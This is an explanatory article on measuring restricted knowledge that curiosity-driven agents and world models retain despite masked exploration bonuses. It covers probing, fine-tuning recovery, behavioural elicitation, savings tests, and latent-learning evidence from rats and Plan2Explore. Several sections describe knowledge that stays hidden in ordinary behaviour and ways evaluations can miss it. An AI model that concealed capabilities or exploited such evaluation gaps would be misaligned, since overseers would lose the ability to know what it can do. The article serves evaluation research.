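# Measuring Residual Restricted Knowledge in Curiosity-Trained Agents and World Models

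## How an agent can learn what it was not rewarded for exploring

Residual restricted knowledge is information that a trained AI system holds in usable form although its designers declared that the system should not acquire it. It may be a set of facts, a skill, or the dynamics of a place, meaning how things there change and respond to actions. The problem is difficult to handle in systems that collect their own training data, since nobody fixes in advance what they will come across. A designer might want a molecule-search program to avoid toxic compounds, or a household robot to learn nothing about one bedroom. An obvious approach is to stop rewarding the system for exploring there, but this affects where the system goes much more than what it learns from whatever it meets on the way. Few researchers have directly tested curiosity-driven systems for such knowledge, so most of the evidence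 comes from related systems such as game-playing world models, navigation agents and language models.

### Reward, world model and curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the expected sum of rewards. The observations, actions and rewards can also be stored in a replay buffer, a record of past experience (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Training uses the buffer to improve the policy and, in some designs, to train a model of the environment.

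Such a model is called a world model. Researchers have used the term for many things, from video generators to simulators (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Here it means a learned model that predicts what will happen next in the environment, given what the agent has observed so far and the action it is about to take. An agent with a good world model can compare plans without carrying them out.

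Reward is often scarce. A robot that earns a point only for reaching one object may wander for a long time before it earns anything, and purely random wandering works badly in all but small environments. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes undirected exploration, which picks exploratory actions at random, from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned so far to steer it towards parts of the environment it has seldom visited or could learn more from.

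A curiosity bonus is a directed method. The agent generates an extra reward for itself, for example from how badly it predicted what happened next. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to two 1991 papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber. One rewarded the world model's raw prediction error, and the other rewarded the drop in that error after a training step. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) adapted prediction-error curiosity to agents that learn from images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. An agent trained this way favours places where it has spent little time or where the dynamics are complicated. As the model gets better at predicting a familiar place, the error and the bonus fall,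 and the agent moves on.

### What the mask changes

*Curiosity in exploring chemical space* (2020) gives the total reward as the reward from the environment plus a weight α times the curiosity term. A masked bonus adds one factor to that sum:

r = r_ext + α · m(s) · e(s)

Here r_ext is the reward from the environment, e(s) is the prediction error, and m(s) is the mask, which equals 0 when the state s is in the restricted region and 1 everywhere else. (Strictly, the error belongs to a transition, made up of a state, an action and the next state, but we write e(s) to keep the formula short.) Bhaskara and Wang let e be any consistent measure of error, whether a distance between the predicted and actual observations, a distance between learned summaries of them, or a negative log-likelihood, and the argument is the same for all of these. When m(s) = 0, the agent receives no extra reward and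 no penalty in the restricted region, however badly its world model predicts there.

The world model learns from a different quantity. In the simplest case its training loss is the same error, added up over the recorded transitions:

L(θ) = Σ e_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, a for the action and s′ for the state that followed. Neither r nor m occurs in this expression. Take any fixed set of recorded transitions, and the loss, along with every correction that training makes to θ, comes out identical with the mask on or off. The prediction error does two jobs, as a reward for the policy and as a teaching signal for the world model, and the mask multiplies it in only one of them.

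Published systems keep the two jobs apart in just this way. The overall objective that Pathak and colleagues minimise is

−λ · E[Σ r] + (1 − β) · L_I + β · L_F

The first term is the expected reward, with a minus sign because the agent should maximise it. L_F is the loss of the forward model, which predicts the next state, and L_I is the loss of an inverse model, which predicts the action from the states before and after it. The weights λ and β balance the terms. A mask would change r but not L_I or L_F.

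The robot system in *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) has the same separation in its training schedule. It first updates the policy on curiosity reward with the vision model held fixed, then updates the vision and world models on replayed experience, each with its own loss. One comparison run removes the vision model's error from the reward but still trains the vision model on whatever images the robot collects. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the DreamerV2 agent, also keeps the world model fixed while the policy learns, so training a policy that has no use for some of the model's knowledge cannot erase that knowledge.

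As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, the world model in the Dreamer family of agents also learns to predict the reward. If the designers include the masked bonus in that reward, masking does change the target of this one loss term. The change may not help them, because the model has to distinguish restricted states from permitted ones to predict a bonus of zero in the right places.

The mask still reduces how much restricted data reaches the world model. The policy decides which transitions enter the buffer, and an agent that loses its incentive to visit a region will normally bring back fewer transitions from it. Amin and colleagues make the general point that an agent that visits only a limited portion of its environment has limited knowledge of it. But the mask does not block the restricted data that does arrive. To block it, designers would have to multiply each term of the loss by m as well,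 or delete restricted transitions from the buffer. Both remedies depend on recognising restricted content wherever it appears.

### Ten rooms, one of them sealed

Suppose a wheeled robot with a camera explores a building of ten rooms along a corridor. The designers restrict room 10 and set the mask to 0 for every position inside it. The room is "sealed" only in the sense that the robot gets no curiosity reward for exploring it. The door is shut but will open if the robot pushes it, and a window beside the door looks onto the corridor.

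Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5 and that the prediction error is 0.8 in any room the robot has never entered and 0.1 in a room it knows well. The robot then receives a bonus of 0.4 per step in a new ordinary room, 0.05 in a familiar one, and nothing in room 10, so it spends its time in rooms 1 to 9. If it enters room 10 once by accident, its bonus is 0, but the transition still contributes an error of 0.8 to the world model's loss, as a transition from any other new room would. The next round of training updates the model to reduce that error.

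The robot could plausibly enter room 10 by chance. The simplest exploration rule that Murphy describes takes a random action with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and four possible actions, the robot has at least a 1 in 40 chance of pushing the door at each step it spends in front of it. Over 200 such steps in training, it would enter about five times on average, and the chance that it never enters is below 1%. Designers often lower ε towards zero during training, but by then the early visits are in the buffer. One refinement repeats the randomly chosen action for several steps in a row, which would carry the robot further into the room. The environment's own reward can also lead it there, because the mask does not change r_ext. If the quickest way to a rewarded object runs through room 10, the policy will learn to take that route.

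*Guardian* (2025) describes a stricter design, which confines the policy to permissible actions. It defines safety by a rule g(s, a) that equals 1 when action a is permissible in state s and 0 when it is not. Setting g = 0 for pushing the door would stop incidental visits, but the agent could still learn the restricted knowledge in other ways.

The window is one of them, and the curiosity bonus makes it worse by rewarding the robot for looking in. The designers tied the mask to the robot's position, so m = 1 when the robot is in the corridor, and it receives the full bonus for whatever it fails to predict about the view through the glass. The bonus depends on what reaches the camera. In an old example of Schmidhuber's, which Pathak and colleagues repeat, an agent watching white noise on a television finds every image new and unpredictable, although neither it nor the television has moved.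 A mask tied to image content would be closer to what the designers meant, but it would require a reliable detector for pictures of room 10.

How much an agent learns this way depends on its design. Pathak and colleagues measure error only in features that help to infer the agent's own actions, so training does not reward their curiosity module for representing things that the agent cannot affect and that cannot affect it. That would filter out much of what happens behind the glass, but perhaps not all of it, because the view shifts as the robot rolls past. A world model trained to predict the whole image has no such filter, and it can learn the room's dynamics without acting on the room. Zhu describes models that learn how scenes change from video alone, with no record of anyone's actions, and a view through the glass of people moving furniture provides much the same data.

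Suppose the designers brick up the window as well. The robot still knows the length of the corridor and the size of nine rooms, so it can work out the width of the tenth by subtraction. If every room it has entered has a radiator under the outer wall, room 10 probably has one too. World models are trained to make this kind of inference from permitted data. An agent seldom observes the full state of its environment, so, in Zhu's formulation, predicting the next observation means inferring both the hidden state and the kind of environment from the history so far. Masking exploration does not prevent such inferences. The designers could prevent them only by thinning out the permitted data, which would make the robot worse at everything else it should be able to do.

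The last route is pretraining, which happens before the agent explores. Many robot systems now start from pretrained models. Zhu gives the examples of RT-2 and OpenVLA, two robot-control models built on networks that had already learned from large collections of images and text. If such a collection included a floor plan of the building or a letting agent's photographs of room 10, the robot would start with restricted content that a masked bonus could not have kept it from learning.

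In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) draw a similar distinction about influence rather than learning. They train agents that have no incentive to control a delicate part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, and stress that this differs from training an agent to leave that part alone. Such an agent may still affect the delicate part systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else, so the method is safe only where these side effects are unlikely to do harm. That condition is hard to meet for restricted knowledge, because the side effect is the learning that the designers wanted to prevent.

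### Exposure, retention, use and display

Asking whether the robot "knows" room 10 may mean asking whether it was exposed to the content, whether it retained anything, whether it can use what it retained, or whether it shows what it retained. These questions can have different answers, and a test that settles one may leave the rest open.

Exposure depends on what was in the training data. A log of positions and images would show much of this, but it would miss the width that the robot worked out from the corridor and anything in earlier, unrecorded training data. An agent may also fail to retain what it was exposed to. Replay buffers have limited room, and Bhaskara and Wang note that a world model can get worse on transitions it had already learned as exploration proceeds elsewhere. A single glimpse of room 10 in the first hour may leave no trace by the thousandth hour.

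The network might also retain information that the robot never uses, such as a faint correlate of the room's floor colour that a statistician could extract from its internal states. Residual knowledge here means restricted content that the trained system holds in usable form, whether or not its behaviour shows it. If the robot's planner could route a path around the table in room 10, the table's position is residual knowledge.

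A robot with residual knowledge may show no sign of it. With no bonus or task in room 10, the robot passes the door every day, as it would if it knew nothing about the room. Suppression is the state in which knowledge is present but does not show in ordinary behaviour. In the masked-bonus case, it can arise without anyone intending it, because the mask removes the reason to act on the knowledge but not the knowledge itself. Observing the robot's ordinary behaviour therefore provides little evidence about whether it has the knowledge.

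### The never-exposed control

Suppose a tester finds that the robot can predict the layout of room 10 with 70% accuracy. A robot that had never been exposed to the room might manage 65%, because rooms in one building resemble each other. The tester therefore has to compare the robot with a never-exposed control, a system trained in the same way but without the restricted content. Fast learning in a new place can also come from general skill, and the tester needs a control to measure how much of it does. Pathak and colleagues found that an agent that had explored the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* explored later levels, which it had never seen, faster than an agent starting from scratch.

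The control has to lack the content by every route the tester cares about. A robot that was locked out of room 10 but could look through the window cannot serve as a control for what can be learned through the window. One good option is to train the control in a second building, identical except that room 10 holds different furniture, so that the two robots have equal amounts of experience and differ only in its content. The tester also needs several controls. Reinforcement learning results vary a great deal between runs, as Murphy warns, so a gap between one robot and one control may be luck.

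The comparison with the control misses restricted facts that both can infer from permitted data. A control trained on the same nine permitted rooms can infer the width of the tenth as well as the robot under test can, so the difference between their scores on that item is zero. Matching the control means only that the robot knows no more than the permitted data would have taught it. Designers who don't want the robot to know the width at all also need its raw score.

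### Four kinds of test

Some tests require only that the tester can observe the system's behaviour and control the conditions, while others require access to its internal states or permission to train it further. In each case, a negative result means that the test found no sign of residual knowledge, which does not establish that the system has none.

Probing requires access to a network's internal states, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. The tester records these states, for example while the robot stands in the corridor, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict a chosen quantity from them, such as whether room 10 contains a table. A negative result means that this probe, trained on these examples, predicted this quantity from these states no better than a matching probe did from the control. The information may still be in another layer, or in a form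 too complex for a small model to decode. A positive result doesn't show that the system uses the information, because a probe can find information that the system never uses.

Fine-tuning recovery requires permission to retrain the system. The tester trains it further on part of the restricted content, then tests it on items left out of that training. For example, the tester might train a robot on the left half of room 10 and test it on the right half. If the robot does better on the right half than a control given the same training, the difference must have come from knowledge it already had. A negative result means that this amount of training, on these items and with these settings, did not raise the robot's score on the held-out items above the control's.

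Behavioural elicitation can test for knowledge by observing only what a system does. The tester sets inputs, goals or rewards under which the system would act on knowledge it holds. For instance, the tester might ask the robot to fetch a lamp from the far corner of room 10 and watch whether it heads straight there or searches. This requires a system that accepts new goals as it runs. If the policy is fixed to one goal, the tester has to train a new policy on top of the old world model, which requires permission to retrain. A negative result means that the system did not act in a way that a control would not in any of the situations tried. The system might still do so in situations that were not tested.

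Timing how fast the system learns the restricted content again also needs the right to retrain, and it cannot even produce a score without a control. The measure is savings, the fraction of training that the system is spared:

savings = 1 − (steps the tested system needs) / (steps the control needs)

with both systems trained to the same level of performance. If the control takes 1,000 steps to learn its way around room 10 and the tested robot takes 600, the savings are 0.4. A negative result is a figure near zero, or below it, and it means that earlier experience gave no measurable head start on this material under this training procedure. Old knowledge can also hide behind new habits: a robot that has learned to keep away from the door may take as long to unlearn that habit as its memory of the room saves it.

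## A molecule-search agent whose curiosity module records where it has been

An agent with a curiosity bonus contains a network that tends to predict well where the agent has been and badly elsewhere. A tester who can query that network could try to use it as a record of the agent's exposure, without training a probe or retraining the agent. The idea of such a record appears in *Curiosity in exploring chemical space*, the 2020 study whose reward formula the masked bonus extends. The study claims to be the first to use self-generated rewards of this kind in molecular design.

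### Building molecules symbol by symbol

The agent in that study writes a molecule as a string in SELFIES, a notation in which every string describes a valid molecule. It appends one symbol at each step until it picks the stop symbol or reaches 35 symbols. The environment's reward comes from one chemical property, and the researchers tried three. QED scores how closely eight properties of a molecule match those of 771 approved oral drugs. Penalised logP favours molecules that dissolve in oil rather than water and are easy to make, with a deduction for rings. The third is similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug.

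The curiosity bonus comes from a separate network that has the same architecture as the agent but shares no weights with it. This network predicts the target property of each molecule the agent builds, and the bonus is the gap between the predicted and real values. Predicting the next state, as Pathak and colleagues' network did, would be pointless here because the next state is only the old string with the chosen symbol added to the end, so a network could predict it perfectly without learning any chemistry.

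The researchers trained three agents for each combination of settings and varied the curiosity weight α from 0 to 1. Agents with α = 1 had the highest average on every target. They averaged 0.918 on QED against 0.889 without curiosity, 10.364 against 9.580 on penalised logP, and 0.239 against 0.186 on similarity to celecoxib.

The penalised logP result depends on very few runs. Only two agents, both curious, found the chain of sulfur atoms that was then the best-known answer, and the researchers had given the agents a sulfur symbol to start from. The others settled on a chain of carbon atoms. *Curiosity in exploring chemical spaces* (Thiede, Krenn and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, explains why. A full sulfur chain scores about 12.5 and a full carbon chain about 10, but after more than three random replacements in the string, the carbon chain scores higher. An agent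 that still makes mistakes therefore scores higher by adding carbon.

The journal version reports an advantage on only two of the three targets. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found a smaller benefit in *Mol-AIR*, where they reran the prediction bonus as a baseline for their own method. It raised the best QED from 0.898 to 0.919, left penalised logP at 10.523 and changed similarity from 0.244 to 0.243. This form of curiosity may therefore not help the search much. The exposure test doesn't depend on whether it does, since the network learns from the molecules it sees either way.

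Other researchers have since changed the source of the bonus. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) used random network distillation (RND), in which the bonus is one network's error in predicting the output of another network with fixed random weights. Park and colleagues combined RND with a count of visits and reached 15.572 on penalised logP and 0.330 on similarity. *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2024) found that a prediction-based bonus produced more varied molecules when researchers also scaled the ordinary reward according to molecular structure.

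Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration to Optimize Structure-Property Learning in Microscopy*, applied the idea to a microscope. One network takes a small patch of a microscope image and predicts the spectrum the instrument would measure there. A second network predicts the first network's error, and the microscope measures next where the predicted error is highest. In a trial on recorded data, the system started with 245 patches and added 200 more, ten at a time. It sampled heavily around domain walls, the boundaries between differently polarised parts of the material, where the link between image and spectrum is hard to learn.

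### From the authors' remark to a test

*Curiosity in exploring chemical space* says that the prediction network in Pathak's design can be seen as "implicitly storing information in its weights" about which areas the agent has visited. It adds that its own network remembers only which molecules the agent has reached, not the actions it took. A tester could treat a low prediction error on restricted inputs as a sign that the agent has encountered something like them.

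This use is an inference, not tested in either version of the study or in the other work discussed here. The most similar method is a measure called unfamiliarity, from *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025). That system learns to predict a molecule's properties and to reconstruct the molecule, and it takes poor reconstruction as a sign that the molecule lies outside its training data. Across more than 30 datasets, unfamiliarity identified such molecules and predicted how well the property classifier would perform. The measure was meant to show when to distrust a model, but the result supports the assumption that error can track familiarity in chemistry.

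A low error isn't enough by itself, because error has several causes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four: too few similar training examples, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity to get the answer right, and training that fails to find the best available fit. Only the first has to do with exposure. The tester can allow for the others, at least roughly, by comparing restricted inputs with permitted ones and the tested system with a never-exposed control:

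F = [E_C(R) / E_C(P)] ÷ [E_T(R) / E_T(P)]

Here E is average error, T is the tested system and C is the control. R is a set of restricted inputs, and P is a set of permitted inputs that both systems have encountered about equally often and that match R in other respects. For molecules, matching inputs might be strings of the same length with similar property values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tested system has an error of 0.30 on restricted molecules and 0.20 on permitted ones, while the control has errors of 0.60 and 0.20. The restricted molecules are harder even for the control, so the tested system's higher error on them doesn't mean it is less familiar with them. Here F = (0.60 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. Relative to the permitted molecules, the tested system makes half the error expected without exposure. A value of F near 1 is a negative result.

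The formula uses ratios because errors shrink everywhere as training continues. Vatsavai and colleagues had the same problem and divided their errors by the mean error to keep the signal steady. Even so, F can't be converted into a number of visits. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that RND's error is a distance with no fixed scale, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on training details.

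### What three curiosity signals record

Forward-model error comes closest to measuring residual knowledge. If an agent's world model predicts restricted transitions better than the control's does, the agent has learned something about how the region behaves. But the tester needs to know what actually happens next in that region to compute the error, and randomness can keep the error high even in places the agent has visited. Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for forward-model error in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict whether an extra step would carry it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 with RND. The error stayed high where the agent spent its time, so a tester would have been wrong to interpret it as unfamiliarity.

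RND avoids this problem because the observation fully determines the target that RND predicts. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce them. Burda and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, changed the proportions while keeping the total constant, and measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. This is good evidence that RND error depends on exposure, at least for simple images. But the fixed network's outputs are arbitrary, so a predictor that reproduces them for room 10 has learned nothing about what happens in room 10. A low RND error is evidence that the agent saw similar observations, but the tester still has to find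 out what the rest of the system learned from them.

The third signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions should agree where they have plenty of data and differ elsewhere. Plan2Explore, a world-model agent, explores by seeking out this disagreement. Random outcomes cause less trouble here than with forward-model error, since networks that have seen many coin tosses can all converge on the same average prediction. The tester can measure disagreement without knowing the true outcome, which also means that agreement alone doesn't show the networks are right.

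Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that the expected squared RND error equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks with matching architectures, trained to convergence on the same inputs. In this idealised case, both signals record where the training data lay. The formula for the variance contains the training inputs but not the answers the networks learned to give, so an ensemble trained on scrambled answers would show the same disagreement as one trained on correct answers. The result doesn't establish how closely real, finite networks follow this rule, but it is a reason not to treat low disagreement as proof of knowledge.

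### How the record can miss exposure

The most serious problem for a masked agent is that its predictor and world model may have trained on different data, depending on how the designers build the mask. The 2020 study included a masked bonus, called greedy curiosity, which was zero for molecules whose target property was worse than the batch average. The mask multiplied the reward, but the predictor trained on each new batch of molecules, with no stated exception for masked ones. In a design like that, a visit to a restricted region would leave a trace in the predictor even though it earned no bonus.

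The designers might instead switch off the whole curiosity module in the restricted region to save computation. The predictor then never trains on restricted inputs, so its error there stays as high as the control's. But the world model learns separately, from the replay buffer, and may have trained on all of those inputs. F would be close to 1 even if the agent could predict the region well.

Even without a mask, the predictor may train on only a fraction of the data. Burda and colleagues trained it on a random 25% of the agent's experience when they ran 128 copies of the game and on about 3% when they ran 1,024, so that the bonus would fade at the same rate regardless of the number of copies. If each transition has one independent chance of selection, the probability that the predictor trains on none of five restricted transitions is 24% in the first case and 85% in the second. The policy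 would still train on all five.

Later training can also erase the trace. The 2020 study warns that a predictor trained only on the newest molecules might forget older ones. As an alternative, the study stored every molecule in a buffer and retrained the predictor from scratch, but only twice, after 200 and 500 episodes. That version of the predictor would never have trained on a molecule that the agent first built in episode 501. Testers can reduce the problem by saving copies of the predictor throughout training and testing each one, but they have to arrange this before training starts.

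The predictor in the molecule search learns one property, such as QED. If the restricted knowledge concerns a different property of the same compounds, the predictor's error is at best indirect evidence about that knowledge.

### How it can raise a false alarm

In this test, low error on inputs the agent never encountered causes false alarms, although designers normally want it in a neural network. Park and colleagues describe it as a weakness of learned curiosity in molecule search, because a network that generalises well makes small errors on unvisited molecules, so the search treats them as visited and stops exploring. When they used RND alone, the bonus rose at first and then fell as the predictor improved on molecules it had not seen. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) likewise lists the signal's gradual disappearance as one of RND's two serious drawbacks.

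Burda and colleagues had considered an extreme version of this objection, in which the predictor learns to copy the fixed network perfectly on every input. They answered that their digit experiment showed ordinary training does not generalise that far. Their answer holds for a small experiment with two kinds of image, but it is less reassuring for an agent trained for a long time on a wide range of inputs, and designers most want to test the finished agent.

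An error can also be low by chance. Zanger and colleagues show that, in their idealised setting, the error of each RND output is a random draw centred on zero, so a single output may have a low error even on an unfamiliar input. Averaging the squared error over K outputs makes this less likely, because its typical relative fluctuation is √(2/K), which is about 141% for one output and 12.5% for 128. Several controls with different random weights would show how much variation remains.

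A well-matched control prevents most false alarms from generalisation, because it generalises from the same permitted data and its error on restricted inputs falls too. But if both systems have almost no error on those inputs, exposure can't lower it much further. The ratio then depends mostly on noise, and the tester can no longer distinguish an agent that visited the region from one that did not.

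## Maze rats and Plan2Explore: knowledge that appears when a reward is added

At best, the prediction-error record can show that an agent has encountered something like the restricted content. To find out whether the agent can use what it learned, a tester can add a reward that can be earned only with that knowledge. Psychologists tried this on rats in 1930, and the Plan2Explore agent followed a similar schedule ninety years later. The rat experiment is the simplest example of knowledge that doesn't show in behavior until there is a reason to use it.

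### Rats that ran a maze without food

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through the same maze once a day and counted each rat's wrong turns. The first group found food at the end every day, and the second group never did. The third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

The third group's errors fell sharply after the rats found food at the end of the run on day 11. On day 12, the first run the food could affect, they did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data. If rats learned only from reward, the third group would have been starting from scratch on day 11, and its errors should then have followed the same course as the always-fed group's in its first few days, as Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*.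 Ormrod reads the data as showing that the third group even overtook the always-fed rats.

Tolman used the term "latent learning" for learning that does not show in behaviour. He proposed that reward affects performance (whether an animal shows what it has learned) rather than learning itself.

The rats' behaviour before day 11 revealed some of what they had learned. Ormrod points out that both groups without food improved somewhat, and Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes the never-fed rats as improving over 17 days, "but not by much". Anyone who had only the records of the first ten days would have concluded that the third group had learned a little, and could not have known that it had learned about as much as the fed rats. The second group had presumably also learned more than it showed, but those rats never had a reason to hurry to the end.

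Psychologists have disputed what the experiment proves. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and listed several persistent errors. One is the claim that the latent-learning experiments show unequivocally that rats can learn without reinforcement. Another is that only a cognitive map, Tolman's term for an internal picture of a place's layout, can explain the results. The first claim is open to doubt because the unfed rats improved slowly. Something other than food may have rewarded them, perhaps release from the maze at the end of each run.

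Half a century earlier, Philip Jensen compared three explanations in his doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957). He judged that one study fitted neither the cognitive account nor the reinforcement account, and that another was a problem only for the cognitive account. He preferred a third theory, which focuses on the responses a situation elicits from the animal.

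The best-known evidence for a map comes from a later experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, published in 1946, which Ormrod also describes. The researchers trained rats on one route to food, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. Few rats chose the alleys next to the blocked one. The most commonly chosen alley pointed towards where the food had been. Changing the available routes, while keeping the reward the same, revealed knowledge that the rats had not needed on the trained route.

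Much of this dispute matters less for residual knowledge than it did for theories of learning. Whether the rats had a map or a well-practised set of turns, the third group had usable knowledge of the maze that its record did not show. It is also easier to check for a hidden reward in software, because designers know every term in the reward they wrote, and a world model's training loss leaves out most or all of that reward.

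### An agent that explores before it has a task

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, trained simulated robots on a schedule much like the third group's. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without a task, and the researchers give it one only afterwards. The first phase is what Amin and colleagues call reward-free exploration, in which the environment's reward does not influence the choice of actions.

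The agent begins with a few episodes of random actions and trains a world model on the recordings. The model turns each camera image into a list of features and keeps a running internal state, s. Alongside it, the agent trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current state and action. Their disagreement is the curiosity bonus:

D(s, a) = Σ (μ_k − μ′)² / (K − 1)

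Here K is the number of networks, μ_k is the prediction of network k, and μ′ is the average prediction. A policy learns to maximise this bonus in sequences generated by the world model, which is called training in imagination. The agent then follows the policy in the real environment, adds what it records to the buffer, and repeats the cycle. Because the policy trains on imagined futures, the agent can seek out places it predicts will be novel, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction error has to visit a place before it can measure its novelty.

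In the second phase, the researchers supply a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each moment. The agent uses it to label its old recordings, learns to predict the reward from its internal state, and trains a new policy in situations simulated by its world model. In the zero-shot version, the agent uses this policy in the environment without collecting more training data. In the few-shot version, it also collects a few episodes while pursuing the task and continues learning from them.

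Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking, hopping and balancing a pole. A perfect score on each task is 1,000. They compared the agent with several others, including Dreamer, which received the task reward from the start, and two that explored without that reward, one using prediction-error curiosity and one acting at random.

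| How the agent explored | Zero-shot score, average of 20 tasks | Few-shot score, average of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 563.58 | 643.73 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 489.26 | 537.95 |
| Random actions | 342.11 | 155.23 |
| Dreamer, with task reward throughout | 694.77 | 700.27 |

In the zero-shot trials, the agents had 3.5 million steps of experience, and Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without encountering the tasks during exploration. In the few-shot trials, it explored for 1 million steps, then had 150,000 steps with the task reward, and reached 92% of Dreamer's average. Most of the apparent gain arises because the few-shot set leaves out several tasks on which Plan2Explore did badly. On the eight tasks in that set, its zero-shot average was 91% of Dreamer's.

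The agent's scores jumped when the task began, much as the rats improved on day 12. During exploration, the agent had sometimes scored high by passing through states that happened to suit the task, which Sekar and colleagues call "coincidental" performance. A tester who had only the exploration scores would have had little idea of what the agent was about to do.

The results for random actions matter for masked agents because a mask removes the incentive to explore a region but doesn't prevent accidental visits. Averaged over 20 tasks, recordings of random behaviour were enough to train a policy to almost half of Dreamer's score, but scores varied widely between tasks. Random data gave 963 on balancing a pole, slightly more than Plan2Explore's 951, but less than 1 on making a two-legged "cheetah" run, where Plan2Explore gave 784. When the pole starts near upright, an agent sees most of what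 it needs whatever it does, while a cheetah moving at random never starts to run. By analogy, a mask should protect content that takes a long run of deliberate actions to reach much better than content near the entrance to the masked region.

Sekar and colleagues also tested how far knowledge from one task extends to others. They trained a Dreamer agent only on making the cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward and on flipping in either direction. It did about as badly as an agent trained on random data, and Plan2Explore did much better on all three tasks. An agent trained towards only one goal may know little outside it, so residual knowledge is probably a bigger problem in agents with a broad curiosity bonus.

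A masked agent would fall somewhere between these two, since it would be curious about nine rooms and indifferent to the tenth. Sekar and colleagues gave their agents the full bonus everywhere and did three training runs per setting, so their scores can't be used to estimate how much a masked agent would retain.

Plan2Explore is also six years old. Its approach matters more now than its scores do, because many researchers want agents to acquire knowledge before they are given a task. Zhu thinks an agent meant for many tasks and places should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, and then adapt it to the task at hand. If designers succeed at this, the agent's ordinary behaviour will show only a small part of what it knows.

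### Using an added reward as a test

To run the test with the lamp in room 10 this way, the tester would freeze the robot's world model and write a reward of 1 for reaching the lamp. The tester would then label the recordings in the buffer, train a new policy in imagination and let the robot try once. A never-exposed control robot would go through the same procedure, and the tester would compare how often each robot reached the lamp over many such trials. The test needs a new policy because the old one may routinely steer the robot past the door. Each trial allows only one try because further attempts would let both robots learn the room during the test.

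The procedure of Sekar and colleagues uses the replay buffer twice. The agent learns to predict reward from the labelled recordings, and its imagined sequences begin from recorded images. If the designers have deleted the buffer, or if no recording shows the lamp, the reward predictor has no examples with a reward of 1, and the policy can't learn to reach the lamp. The robot would then fail even if its world model predicted room 10 well. The tester could supply a few labelled images of the lamp to both robots, but these images are restricted content, so the test would then measure what the robot can do with a hint.

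A badly chosen reward can also hide knowledge. In Plan2Explore's results for a simulated two-legged walker, the agent scored 911 at walking but only 331 at standing, where random data gave 302. The benchmark's walking reward requires the body to be upright, so an agent that scores 911 at walking must be standing nearly all the time. Exploration had evidently provided what the agent needed to stand, even if the two scores came from separate runs. A tester who measured only standing would have found almost no advantage over random data and might have reported a negative result.

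In practice, evaluators can try several rewards that depend on the same knowledge. A robot that fails to fetch the lamp might still find the shortest way out when it starts inside the room. The control has to attempt the same tasks, because any system that attempts enough tasks will do well on one of them by luck.

### Savings and relearn time

Some knowledge is too weak to produce success on the first attempt but still speeds up later learning. Savings measure this head start as S = 1 − n_tested / n_control, where n is the number of training episodes a system needs to reach the required level.

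The measure goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who described it in *Memory* (1885). He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself relearning them. Often he could no longer recite a list but still relearned it faster than he had first learned it, so he used the time saved to measure how much he had retained. After a month he still saved about a fifth of the original time. He used his own first attempt as the control. A masked agent has no such baseline because nobody timed its accidental learning, so n_control has to come from a separate system that was never exposed.

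Machine unlearning researchers try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. They use a closely related measure called relearn time, the amount of training the model needs to regain its former performance on the removed data. A short relearn time is ambiguous by itself, since any model learns easy material quickly. Dividing relearn time by the time a model trained without the data needs to reach the same performance gives 1 − S.

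The value of S depends on which runs the tester counts. By day 12, Tolman and Honzik's third group had found food once, and the always-fed group had found it eleven times. If the always-fed rats needed all eleven rewarded runs to reach their day-12 level, then S = 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91. But both groups had made eleven runs, so S is zero if the tester counts every run. The first figure is the right one for measuring residual knowledge because it leaves out the third group's ten unrewarded runs, whose effect the test is meant to detect.

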